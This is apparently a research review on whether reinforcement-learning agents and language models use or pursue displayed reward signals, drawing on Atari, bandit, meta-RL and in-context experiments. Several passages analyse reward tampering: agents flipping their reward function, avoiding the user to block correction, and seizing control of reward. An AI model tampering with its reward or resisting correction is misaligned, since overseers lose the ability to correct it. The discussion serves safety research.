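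With language models, a change of wording can affect more than the outcome being tested. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably drew attention to the danger, but the test, applied naively, would imply that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user. Telling a model about a fake reward switch carries a similar risk, because the message itself may make the model more careful.

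### When an agent has a reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues start from an agent's objective instead of its behaviour. They draw decision problems as causal influence diagrams, in which squares represent the agent's decisions, circles represent facts about the world and diamonds represent the quantities that the agent maximises. A solid arrow shows that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

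An agent's objective can give it a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a diamond. If every path from the thing to a diamond passes through another of the agent's decisions, the only such reason is to make the thing more informative.

This makes the difference between using a signal and pursuing it precise. In a diagram of the corridor, one path runs from the agent's action to the coin, the reward and then the display, while another runs from the action to the switch and straight to the display. For the pursuing policy, the display is the diamond, so the path through the switch gives the policy a reason to go left. For the feedback policy, the diamond is the reward, and the display has only a dotted arrow into the next decision. This policy has a reason to keep the display informative, and the switch would make it less so.

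The main diagrams of Everitt and colleagues show a reward function that the agent can change. At step t, the world is in state S_t, the reward function has settings Θ_t, and the agent receives the reward R(S_t; Θ_t). The agent's action can affect the next reward through the next state, as the designers intend, or through the next settings. An agent that plans for the rewards it will later observe can use either path, so it may have a reason to tamper with the reward function.

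In a version of their grid game with one diamond and two rocks, one square flips the sign of the reward for rocks and another flips it for diamonds. Visiting the user sets both rewards to the values the user wants. The reward function starts out wrong, giving 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. An agent that plans for its later rewards flips the sign for diamonds, delivers the diamond and both rocks, and then receives 3 per step, although this outcome is worth −1 by the user's standard.

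The alternative is an agent that judges every plan by the reward function it has now. At step k, with m as the last step, its objective changes as follows:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Under the initial settings, delivering everything is worth 1 per step and delivering only the rocks is worth 2. Flipping the sign for diamonds doesn't make delivering everything any better, because the agent doesn't use the new settings to judge that plan.

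Such an agent may still have a reason to protect its reward function, because if the settings change, its later decisions will serve the new ones. An agent that accounts for this avoids the user as well as the special squares, and keeps delivering rocks. Everitt and colleagues also count preventing updates as tampering. If the agent instead plans as though its current settings will govern all its later decisions, it doesn't avoid the user, and it receives the correction and delivers the diamond as intended.

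Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward for a step depends on the state of the world and not on the settings in force at that step. If the settings also carry no information about how the world will develop, the agent that foresees changes in its settings can have no reason to interfere except to protect them. These assumptions can fail. An agent whose reward function others can read might change that function to convince them that it will cooperate, and an agent that foresees changes might alter the settings to learn something from the user's reaction.

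The diagrams can rule out a reason to tamper but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent maximises a specified quantity, and leave aside whether training produces a policy with that aim. Their analysis therefore covers what a policy that pursues reward has reason to do, but not whether showing an agent its reward will produce such a policy.

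An agent also needs more than a display to judge plans by its current reward function, because it has to simulate future states and score them. This is easiest when the agent knows its reward function, according to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). A display gives only the function's output for states the agent has reached.

Everitt and colleagues describe a design for agents that must infer what the designers want. The agent treats feedback only as evidence about the intended reward. Under assumptions like those above, its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. But the designers have to specify how the feedback relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relation from data.

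Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that has to work out for itself what its reward refers to. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the designers, and Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation could refute this. The agent would then have a reason to take control of the reward.

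*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes the feedback so that less depends on how the agent interprets it. The supervisor rates an action chosen separately from the one the agent carries out, so an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't earn a better rating. The paper shows that this removes the incentive to tamper for a certain class of corruptions and also works in complex 3D environments.

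## Scores on the screen in video games

Agents that learn Atari games usually work from the same picture a human player sees. The standard set-up shrinks it to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the four latest frames so the network can detect movement. The picture includes the score unless someone covers it. When points are the training reward, the score is a running total of the agent's reward.

The rules of an Atari game never change, so the feedback policy from the corridor would gain little from seeing the score. The landmark policy, however, could use the score to track progress through the game.

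Researchers suspected early on that showing the score on the screen was a problem. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) studied DQN, an early Atari-playing network that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the highest. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. After the first wall comes an identical second one, and only the score shows which wall the player is on. The best networks of the time scored around 450, roughly the points available from one wall. Zahavy and colleagues thought the networks' skills might be tied too closely to the scores displayed during the first wall, and suggested training an agent without the score pixels.

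In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a network to infer the reward from what happens in a game. They blacked out the score in all seven of their Atari games because the network could otherwise have gotten the reward directly from it. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

### What a saliency map measures

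Zahavy and colleagues based their suspicion on saliency maps. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's input, and its brightest areas are those where a change would most alter the network's output. One way to make it is to compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, instead blur a small patch of the latest frame, run the network with and without the blur, and record the difference:

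$$S(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\rVert^2$$

Here I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames up to time t, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the last frame blurred around pixel (i, j). The network's raw outputs, π_u, contain one number per action, and the network then converts these numbers into probabilities. Repeating the calculation for patches all over the frame produces the map.

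A saliency map can highlight part of the screen that has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the raw outputs for "left" and "right" are 2 and 0, which gives "left" a probability of 88%. If blurring the ball changes them to 1 and 1, the saliency of the ball is ½(1² + 1²) = 1, and the probability of "left" drops to 50%. If blurring the score changes them to 4 and 2, the saliency of the score is ½(2² + 2²) = 4, but the probability stays at 88% because it depends only on the difference between the outputs. The map would show the score as four times as important as the ball.

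Many systems train a second network, usually called the critic, to predict returns. The reward still to come often depends on how far the game has gone, so the score can help the critic even if the choice of action doesn't depend on it. Greydanus and colleagues found that the areas of the screen that matter most to the critic are generally very different from those that matter to the policy. The maps of Zahavy and colleagues showed DQN's value estimates, so they don't establish that the score affected its moves.

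Saliency maps did pass one test with a known answer. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's next move, then trained networks to imitate the expert. Control networks got random values in the same pixels. Both kinds performed at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly showed that the networks given real hints focused on those pixels, unlike the controls.

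Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, were more sceptical. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with any further experiment, and the claim about DQN and the score was not among them. They also objected that blurring or recolouring pixels creates pictures the game would never draw, so the network's output for those pictures may not mean much. In one test, a Breakout agent's map highlighted the area around a tunnel in the bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming for it. But when they mirrored the wall, the highlighting didn't follow the tunnel. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them.

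In a later example, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle, which the game moves up and down with the ball. Maps of these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would wrongly assume that the agents follow the ball. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested agents against an opponent that freezes while the ball is flying towards the agent, which should make the game no harder. The scores of agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, fell from a perfect 21 to about −4.

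### Sonic and the timer

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment on Sonic the Hedgehog much like the one Zahavy and colleagues had suggested. Their benchmark has 47 training levels and 11 unseen test levels. The agent is rewarded for moving right, so the score is not the training reward. But the display in the corner, which includes a timer, changes in step with the agent's progress through a level.

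Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer, as well as clouds and background textures. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000, the level to which they trained the ordinary agents. A scoreboard doesn't show enemies or gaps in the ground, so this agent must have used the numbers to time its moves.

Song and colleagues also covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle throughout training and tested the resulting agents on the unseen levels. The average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 (8%) for NatureCNN, a simple network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 (11%) for IMPALA, a more complex one. The paper gives a standard deviation of 40 between runs without stating the number of runs alongside it. If there were three runs per condition, the standard error of each difference would be about 33, and the gains would be 2.7 and 3.7 standard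 errors. Since both networks improved, chance is an unlikely explanation.

This is good evidence that the agent used the landmark policy, with the display serving as a clock. On a familiar level, the same timer reading always comes just before the same obstacle, but on a new level it doesn't. The experiment provides no evidence of pursuit. Points on the scoreboard earned no reward, and going out of its way to collect them would have slowed the agent's progress and so reduced its reward.

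Song and colleagues use a simplified control problem to explain why training doesn't get rid of such a habit. Let s be the true state of the game, and let Ps be the best action, where P is a matrix. The agent observes two transformed copies of the state. One, W_c s, has the same form on every level, as Sonic and the enemies do. The other, W_ℓ s, has a different form on each level ℓ, like the backdrop and the timer readings. A linear policy can work out the best action from either copy, or from any mixture of the two:

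$$a=\alpha\,P\,W_c^{\top}(W_c s)+(1-\alpha)\,P\,W_\ell^{\top}(W_\ell s)=Ps$$

Both matrices satisfy WᵀW = I, so this holds for every α, and all these policies earn the same reward on level ℓ. On a new level m, the second term becomes (1 − α)P W_ℓᵀW_m s, which is generally wrong, and only the policy with α = 1 still works. Song and colleagues prove that in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent from a random start can't remove the second term.

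### Four false scores in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to cover every passage in a grid while avoiding enemies, and the agent's reward is the points it earns. Atrey and colleagues trained an agent on the game for 40 million steps and were surprised to find that the score was often as bright on its saliency maps as the player's character.

They considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with higher reward. Or, because Amidar runs the same way every time, it might have memorised a route as something like a lookup table from scores to moves.

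They altered the score while the trained agent was playing. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets an experimenter set any part of the game's state, so the game itself drew every image on the screen. They recorded the first 1,000 steps of play and averaged over 50 samples.

| Alteration | What the display showed | Harm to play |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One number between 0 and 200 for the whole game | Less |
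| Decremented | 3,000 at first, then 1 to 20 less at every step | Less |
| Intermittent reset | Back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | More |
| Random | A new number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps | More |

All four alterations changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The two that made the score jump around hurt its performance the most. These results show that this agent did not ignore the score, provided that only the display changed.

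Neither explanation predicts the pattern very well. If the agent had taken a rising score as a sign that it was doing well, a score that fell at every step should have misled it badly. If it had used only the score to look up its place in a memorised route, a fixed score would have kept it at one entry, and a score near 3,000 would probably have matched no entry. Perhaps the network combines the score with what is on the board, and works better with a number that stays still or changes steadily than with one that jumps. An experimenter could test the lookup explanation more directly by displaying the score from 100 steps earlier. An agent that looks up its moves by score should then make the moves it memorised for that earlier point.

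The agent might also have come to depend on the score by accident, without this ever helping it in training. Networks like this one can fail when a familiar part of the picture changes. When Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues replaced the player's figure in Amidar with a paint roller, without changing the rules, the average score of PPO agents fell from 565 to 150. When they turned the enemies into pigs instead, the agents still scored 555. So if changing part of the picture lowers the reward, the network is sensitive to that part, but the drop doesn't show what the network uses it for.

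The saliency maps did not help to choose between the explanations. Under every alteration, the score stayed about as bright on the maps as in the unaltered game, even when the agent played worse. For one type of map, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness were weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27, so the strongest accounted for less than 8% of the variation. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations were statistically insignificant, but their appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four.

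These results don't show whether the agent pursued the displayed score. Points were the training reward, and no alteration let the agent raise the displayed score without earning points. A policy that pursued the number could have played worse when it became unreliable, but so could a policy that used the number only as a landmark.

### A reward model that reads the score

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined reward models instead of agents. They trained networks to predict the true reward for each step from the screen, using games played by an expert agent. The reward was 1 when the agent scored and 0 otherwise.

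In Breakout, the saliency maps of the reward model were brightest at the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player shoots enemies and rescues divers, they were brightest at the score. The maps differ because Seaquest updates its score in the same frame for which the model has to predict the reward, while Breakout updates its score one step later, too late to help with the prediction. In Seaquest, the model can therefore predict the reward by detecting that the digits have changed, without interpreting them.

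Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by removing the score. The Breakout model still output 0 and 1 at the right moments, while the Seaquest model's output became much noisier. A one-step delay had determined whether a network relied on the visible reward or learned something about the game.

This result is about a reward model, not a policy, so it doesn't directly support any of the four policies. But it shows another way an agent can come to work for a display. If an agent trains on a reward model that responds to the digits, it gets reward for changing them. In Seaquest the agent can't change the digits without scoring, so this does no harm.

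Michaud and colleagues describe a grid game in which a similar error could be harmful. The agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which hid the block from view. The reward model learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, even when the experimenters had deleted the block. If the game had contained an object that destroys goal blocks, this model would have rewarded the agent for going to that object.

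They also trained policies with PPO for 10 million steps, with and without the score on the screen. Some policies trained on the true reward and others on the output of the reward model, which had learned with the score visible. The table gives each policy's true return.

| Game | Reward used to train the policy | Score shown | Score removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | True reward | 360.3 | 258.5 | −28% |
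| Breakout | Reward model | 141.9 | 90.1 | −37% |
| Seaquest | True reward | 1,746 | 934 | −47% |
| Seaquest | Reward model | 712 | 540 | −24% |

Michaud and colleagues describe these figures as the return of "a PPO policy" and don't report the number of runs or error bars, so each figure may come from a single run. A comparison in Seaquest suggests that chance played a part. Removing the score should have hurt the policies trained on the reward model more, because they lost the display and also received a noisier reward. Yet their return fell by a smaller percentage than that of the policies trained on the true reward.

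The policies trained on the true reward are more informative here, because removing the score changed only what the networks saw. If the drop is real, the display helped these agents earn points, as it would help a landmark policy. But PPO also trains a critic, which may have used the score to make better predictions. The policy could then have learned faster without using the score itself, so the drop is also compatible with the ignoring policy.

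In Sonic, by contrast, agents did better without the display. The two results are consistent because the display is useful as a landmark only where it still marks the same thing as in training. Song and colleagues tested their Sonic agents on new levels, while Michaud and colleagues tested theirs on the game they had trained on.

### Later games with altered screens

More recent work confirms that agents can play some of these games well without seeing the score. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) started from a strong agent that saw the whole screen. The agent's saliency maps in Pong highlighted the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. Li and colleagues considered both unnecessary, since the Pong opponent plays the same way whatever the score.

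They then covered parts of the screen in twelve Atari games and trained new agents on recordings of the strong agent's play. Their algorithm assumes the worst about any action that the strong agent didn't take. In Pong, the new agents averaged 21.0 points over five runs, compared with 20.8 for the strong agent. They also scored higher in Gopher (7,327 against 5,481) and ChopperCommand (1,658 against 1,280), but lower in Boxing (71.5 against 89.0).

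In all four of these games, the covers hid the score, but they also hid the opponent in Pong, half the ring in Boxing, the gopher's tunnels and the helicopter's radar. The results therefore can't isolate the effect of the score. Ordinary DQN agents learned very little on the covered screens within a million steps, but the main comparison doesn't include one that saw the whole screen, so the covers may not be the reason.

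To detect whether an agent is pursuing the displayed score, an experimenter would have to make the display go up somewhere that earns no points, like the connected switch in the corridor. HackAtari, which Blüml, Tatai and colleagues used to alter Pong, might make this possible because it overwrites values in the game's memory. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and the examples they describe change opponents, obstacles, colours and layouts.

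But overwriting the stored score can also change how the game behaves. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, noticed that no agent scored more than 864 in Breakout, because the game doesn't restore the bricks after the second wall. They got round this by resetting the stored score to 432 whenever it reached 864, which made the game put the bricks back. To change only what the agent sees, an experimenter can paint new digits onto the picture and leave the stored score alone.

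A network that sees only the last four frames would also be a poor subject for this experiment, because once training has stopped, it can't discover and remember that standing in a certain corner raises the score. A fair test needs an agent with a longer memory that has trained on games where different things raise the score, so that it has learned to work out what raises it in each new game.

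## Agents that need the reward as an input

An Atari agent can often play without seeing its score because the game's rules stay the same across episodes. Other agents train on tasks whose rules change between episodes, and their designers give them the reward as an input because they would fail without it. If relying on a reward were enough to make an agent pursue it, the effect should be clearest in these agents.

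### Learning within an episode

Two groups independently arrived at nearly the same design. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave a network four inputs at every step: the state of the environment, the agent's last action, the reward for that action, and a flag that marks the end of an attempt. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave theirs the last action and reward, plus the step number, the current observation or both. Both networks are recurrent, meaning they carry a block of numbers from each step to the next as memory.

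The training program draws a task at random from a family of related tasks, clears the memory and lets the agent act. It then adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward, and draws new tasks. With m for the task, 𝒟 for the family and x_t for the observation at step t, the objective (leaving out the discount on later rewards) is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid x_0,a_0,r_0,\dots,a_{t-1},r_{t-1},x_t)$$

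The reward still weights the updates as well.

Duan and colleagues kept the agent's memory through several attempts at the same task, so those attempts form one episode in the sense used here. *RL²* agents therefore gain by exploring early, because what they find out raises the reward of every later attempt. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of this line of work up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, makes the same point.

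After training, the experimenters freeze the weights and test the agent on new tasks. The agent can then store what it learns only in its memory, so the network itself has become a learning algorithm. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning.

Both groups tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between several arms that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. With ten arms and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' agent averaged 83.5 points, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method from the mathematical theory of bandits. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent scored lower than the Gittins index, by 438.9 to 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when it was trained to imitate it, so the lower score was due to the reinforcement learning rather than the network.

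Wang and colleagues also trained agents without the reward input and left everything else unchanged. These agents performed at chance level on every bandit task.

### Ten pulls on two arms

The easiest of those tasks has two arms. One gives 1 point with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. Suppose an episode lasts ten pulls, and the experimenter randomly chooses which arm is which before each episode. A policy that can't see the reward can't tell which arm is better. It earns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points per pull, or 5 points per episode, whatever order it pulls the arms in.

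A simple policy does much better by repeating an arm that has just given a reward and switching arms otherwise. Its first pull still has an expected reward of 0.5. If that pull is on the good arm, it gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the policy stays. If it is on the bad arm, it gives no reward with probability 0.9 and the policy switches to the good one. Either way, the next pull is on the good arm with probability 0.9, and the same holds for every later pull. Each of these nine pulls has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the expected total for the episode is 0.5 + 9 × 0.82 = 7.88.

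The experimenter now freezes the policy and inverts the display, so that it reads 0 when a pull earns a point and 1 when it doesn't. On the good arm, the policy sees a 0 with probability 0.9 and switches arms. On the bad arm, it sees a 1 with probability 0.9 and stays. Either way, the next pull is on the good arm with probability 0.1, so it earns an average of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 points. The policy earns an average of 0.5 + 9 × 0.18 = 2.12 points in total, well below the 5 that a blind policy earns. The display still averages 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 per pull after the first, as it did before the inversion.

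A policy that uses the reward more skilfully does worse when the display is inverted. The best possible policy tallies all results so far, counting both a payout from one arm and a failure of the other as evidence for the first arm. It earns about 8.38 points with an accurate display and 1.62 with an inverted one.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) tests a less extreme version on a real network. Its Decision-Pretrained Transformer reads a record of past actions and rewards and picks the next action. The network chose among five arms 500 times, while a trained attacker could alter the displayed reward on 40% of the pulls. Its regret, the points lost compared with always pulling the best arm, rose from 11.5 with accurate rewards to 59.4 under attack. Choosing at random would have lost about 167 points, so the network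 still benefited from reading the rewards even when some were false.

### Aiming for a requested return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced an agent that uses the reward quite differently. Their Decision Transformer learns from recordings of earlier play instead of from its own attempts. At each step, it receives the state, the actions and states of recent steps, and a number called the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the recording. It learns to predict the recorded action. For a choice between separate actions, the quantity that training reduces is

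$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t\mid R_t,\,s_t,\,\text{recent steps}\big),\qquad R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i$$

Here the reward is only an input. The network learns which actions go with which returns, so a recording of terrible play counts as much in training as one of excellent play.

Nobody knows the future return when the agent is deployed, so an operator enters the return they want as a target. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from that target and passes the remainder to the network as the new target.

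In the fork game, a left turn returns 1 and a right turn returns −1. A Decision Transformer trained on recordings of both turns goes left when the operator requests 1 and right when the operator requests −1. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' returns followed the requested ones, and Joseph, in *decision transformer interpretability*, says such a network can generate agents of varying quality. In practice, operators want good play, and according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), they generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return.

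The agent can also infer from the falling target what reward it has received. In the two-armed bandit, the target drops from 9 to 8 if the last arm pulled gave a reward and stays at 9 if it didn't. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that only the latest target matters for choosing an action and that the earlier ones are redundant. This can be true only if the rest of the input fully describes the situation. In the bandit, the agent needs the earlier targets too, because a single target doesn't show which arm has been giving rewards.

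Requesting a high return is risky if the recordings contain cheating. Suppose a few players found a bug that inflates the recorded score. The highest returns would then come from their actions, so if an operator requested an impossibly high return, the agent would probably exploit the bug, even though it had no reason to prefer a high score.

### Policies that see nothing else

Byrd and colleagues wanted a policy that would still work after a complete change in the agent's sensor inputs. Their policies, which read only rewards, moved a point, balanced a pole and raced a car. Such a policy doesn't need to relearn anything if the old and new versions of a task share their rewards, actions and physics.

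The first transfer test changed the colours on the screen. Average scores hardly moved in the point task (97.1 to 96.0) or pole balancing (759 to 755), and fell from 775 to 716 in car racing. The racing drop is little more than one standard error over 50 trials, and the new colours can't have caused it because the policy never sees the screen. Harder tests moved the racing policy from a flat, top-down game to a 3D version, and then to a simulated Stretch robot in scans of two real buildings. It drove successfully in all of them without further training.

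These results depend on how much information the reward contains. In the buildings, a program computed the reward from the robot's position and heading relative to a recorded route, so the policy received a running measure of how well it was following the route even though it had no camera. For the racing game, Byrd and colleagues had to replace the original reward, which was too sparse, with one that depends at every moment on the distance to the next waypoint and the car's direction.

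In two dimensions, the policy needs at least two exploratory moves to find its position. When Byrd and colleagues added dimensions to the point task, the policy that saw only reward fell from 98.7% of the maximum reward in one dimension to 57.2% in six, while one that saw its position stayed above 99%. Training on reward alone also worked poorly. They added a training penalty for deviating from the actions of an expert that could see the full state, which helped a little in the two simpler tasks and a lot in car racing.

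In another experiment, the policy read an estimated reward instead of the true one. A second network, trained on 100,000 samples, estimated the reward for pole balancing from images. The policy scored 736 with these estimates, compared with 836 with true rewards. An ordinary policy that relied on a similar network to estimate the full state scored 189, no better than random actions.

### The information condition

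Training favours reading the reward when the reward carries information about the right action that the agent can't get elsewhere. This is when the display raises the expected return, as in the earlier formula for a display's value.

In a two-armed bandit, other information can quickly replace the reward. Suppose a lamp lights up beside one arm at the start of each episode. The table compares the best policies with and without access to the reward.

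| Lamp | Points without reading the reward | Points when reading it | Gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 8.38 | 3.38 |
| Marks the good arm in 90% of episodes | 8.20 | 8.78 | 0.58 |
| Always marks the good arm | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

With a perfect lamp, a policy can follow the lamp and never look at the display. Inverting the display would then cost it nothing.

Alver and Precup tried something similar in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021). They argue that such an agent uses rewards to work out which task it is in. In the bandit, one payout from an arm raises the probability that it is the good arm from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. They used a simpler bandit, in which one arm always paid and the other never did. They compared a normal agent with one whose memory they wiped after every pull, but which they told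 which task it was in from the second pull on. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then always chose correctly, averaging 9.5 points out of ten. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both searched on the first attempt and walked straight to the goal on the second.

Alver and Precup's comparison shows that an agent no longer needs to remember its rewards once something else identifies the task. They conclude that the normal agent's memory holds a belief about which task it faces, but the comparison doesn't quite establish that, because two agents can play equally well for different reasons.

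The reward may also supply missing information about something other than what earns reward, such as the agent's own speed. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, trained a simulated walking robot that could sense its position and joint angles but not its speed. Adding past rewards to its inputs raised its return from 982 to 1,345. They suggest that the reward helped to reveal the missing speed. This was the largest effect of adding rewards in that group of tasks.

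Ni and colleagues also searched for the best set of inputs for each kind of problem. The best agents took the reward as an input in tests of meta-reinforcement learning, where the goal varies from episode to episode, but not in tests where the robot's friction and density vary, which an agent can infer from how its body moves. Both results fit the information condition, as does the behaviour of the agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres and neglected its rewards.

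The condition describes what training favours and not everything that a network may pick up, such as the Amidar agent's dependence on its score.

### Steering by the display and pursuing it

The simple bandit policy can reasonably be said to pursue the displayed number already. When the experimenter inverts the display, the policy keeps the displayed number high and loses real points. By Hubinger's criterion, its goal refers to the display. Agents trained on large families of tasks can also discover what raises the number in a task they have never seen, which is most of the skill a reward-seeker would need.

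These agents also give up immediate reward for more reward later. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, nine arms gave 1 point, one gave 5, and an eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1. The eleventh arm's reward identified the 5-point arm, so 0.2 meant arm 2, for example. An agent with five pulls learned to start with the eleventh arm, although it gave only 0.55 points on average and a random pick from the other ten would average 1.4. This plan earns an average of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 points, while trying the other arms one by one would average 11. The network that chose the arms also predicted future reward from the same memory, so its choices could draw on that prediction.

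However, the inverted bandit is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that arm A is the good one and arm B the bad one. With the display inverted, A shows a 1 on 10% of pulls and B on 90%, which is exactly what the agent would see in a normal episode where B is the good arm. An agent that cared only about real points would therefore mistake B for the good arm, make the same choices and lose the same amount, so the test can't show what an agent wants.

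Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling, a simple, standard bandit method, against the attack that had misled their network. Its regret rose from 8.7 to 97.7, a larger increase than the network's. Thompson sampling estimates each arm's average reward and does not value the displayed reward for its own sake, so false rewards can badly mislead an agent that is not pursuing them.

The experiment with eleven arms also counts against the idea that the agent pursues reward. On the informative arm, a payout of 0.2 was no worse a result than 0.9, because each payout identified another arm, which the agent then pulled. The Decision Transformer is an even clearer case, because it will aim for a low return if an operator requests one.

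Agents can also learn to discount false reward displays. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained their network further on bandits in which attackers corrupted the rewards, using the arm that was actually best as the correct answer. Under the attack that had produced a regret of 59.4, the retrained network's regret was 24.8. With accurate rewards it was 13.0, only slightly worse than before. So a network can use a reward display without always treating it as accurate. But this network was trained to discount false rewards, so the result can't show what goal a network learns when every display in its training is accurate.

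Alver and Precup report that an agent trained with the RL² method to run a simulated ant robot forwards could not run it in the opposite direction. This also suggests that the agent had no general desire for a high reward, which would have given it a reason to try, though it may simply have lacked the skill.

These experiments show only that the agents condition their actions on a displayed reward. To show that an agent pursues the displayed number, an experiment would have to find that the agent still chooses the high number when it knows the number no longer means points. None of these experiments created that situation, as the switch in the corridor does for an agent that knows the switch earns no points.

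## Language models shown scores in their context

To show a bandit network its reward, engineers have to build an input for it and train the network to use it. With a language model, an experimenter can write "Reward: 3" after an answer and ask for another one. If the answers get better as scored attempts accumulate in the context, the model has improved without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. No learning algorithm uses the scores in these experiments, so they measure how a model responds to a displayed number and provide much less evidence about what training with that number on display would do.

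### Retrying the same problem

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. The model made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. A second copy of the model, with a different prompt, scored every step from 0 to 3 according to whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. The first copy's context included its earlier attempts and their scores. Its prompt alternated between asking for an answer completely different from all earlier ones and asking for one that would score higher.

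One attempt to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 began with 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9 and 13. This step scored 3. The next step, 13 − 6 = 7, left only 7 and 9, and it scored 0. The drop to 0 shows that the second step was the mistake. A model that keeps the first step can still reach 24 with 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24.

GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems at least once when it had scored attempts in its context. It solved 49% with fifty independent attempts and 47% with Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises its own answers in words.

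A single attempt solved 6% of the problems. If every problem had the same 6% chance, fifty independent attempts would solve 95% of them, so on many problems the model must keep failing in the same way. Asking for a different answer might therefore help, with or without scores. Song and colleagues checked this by asking for a different answer every time without showing scores, and the model did clearly worse than with scores. It also did worse when they set every score to 0. But they never asked for a better answer in the unscored version, and the zeros marked even the model's good steps as dead ends. They did not test how well the model solves problems when high and low scores are swapped.

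Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the numbers themselves can help. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. They scored each attempt by the share of the real abstract's text that it recovered. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, while 200 attempts in which the model could see its earlier scores reached 0.59. The model could not have remembered these abstracts, so the score was its only guide to their content besides the titles. However, the score doesn't penalise extra words, and the description of the experiment mentions no length limit, so part of what the model learned may be that longer abstracts score higher.

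Song and colleagues also examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, as it processed earlier pieces of creative writing that they had randomly labelled 1 or 10. Attention heads determine which earlier words the model draws on. In 29% of the heads examined, attention to a piece varied with its label at the 5% significance level, compared with the 5% expected by chance. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough to reach significance, so the individual effects may be tiny. The labels do affect the model's attention, but this test doesn't measure whether they change what it writes next.

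### Feedback in place of labels

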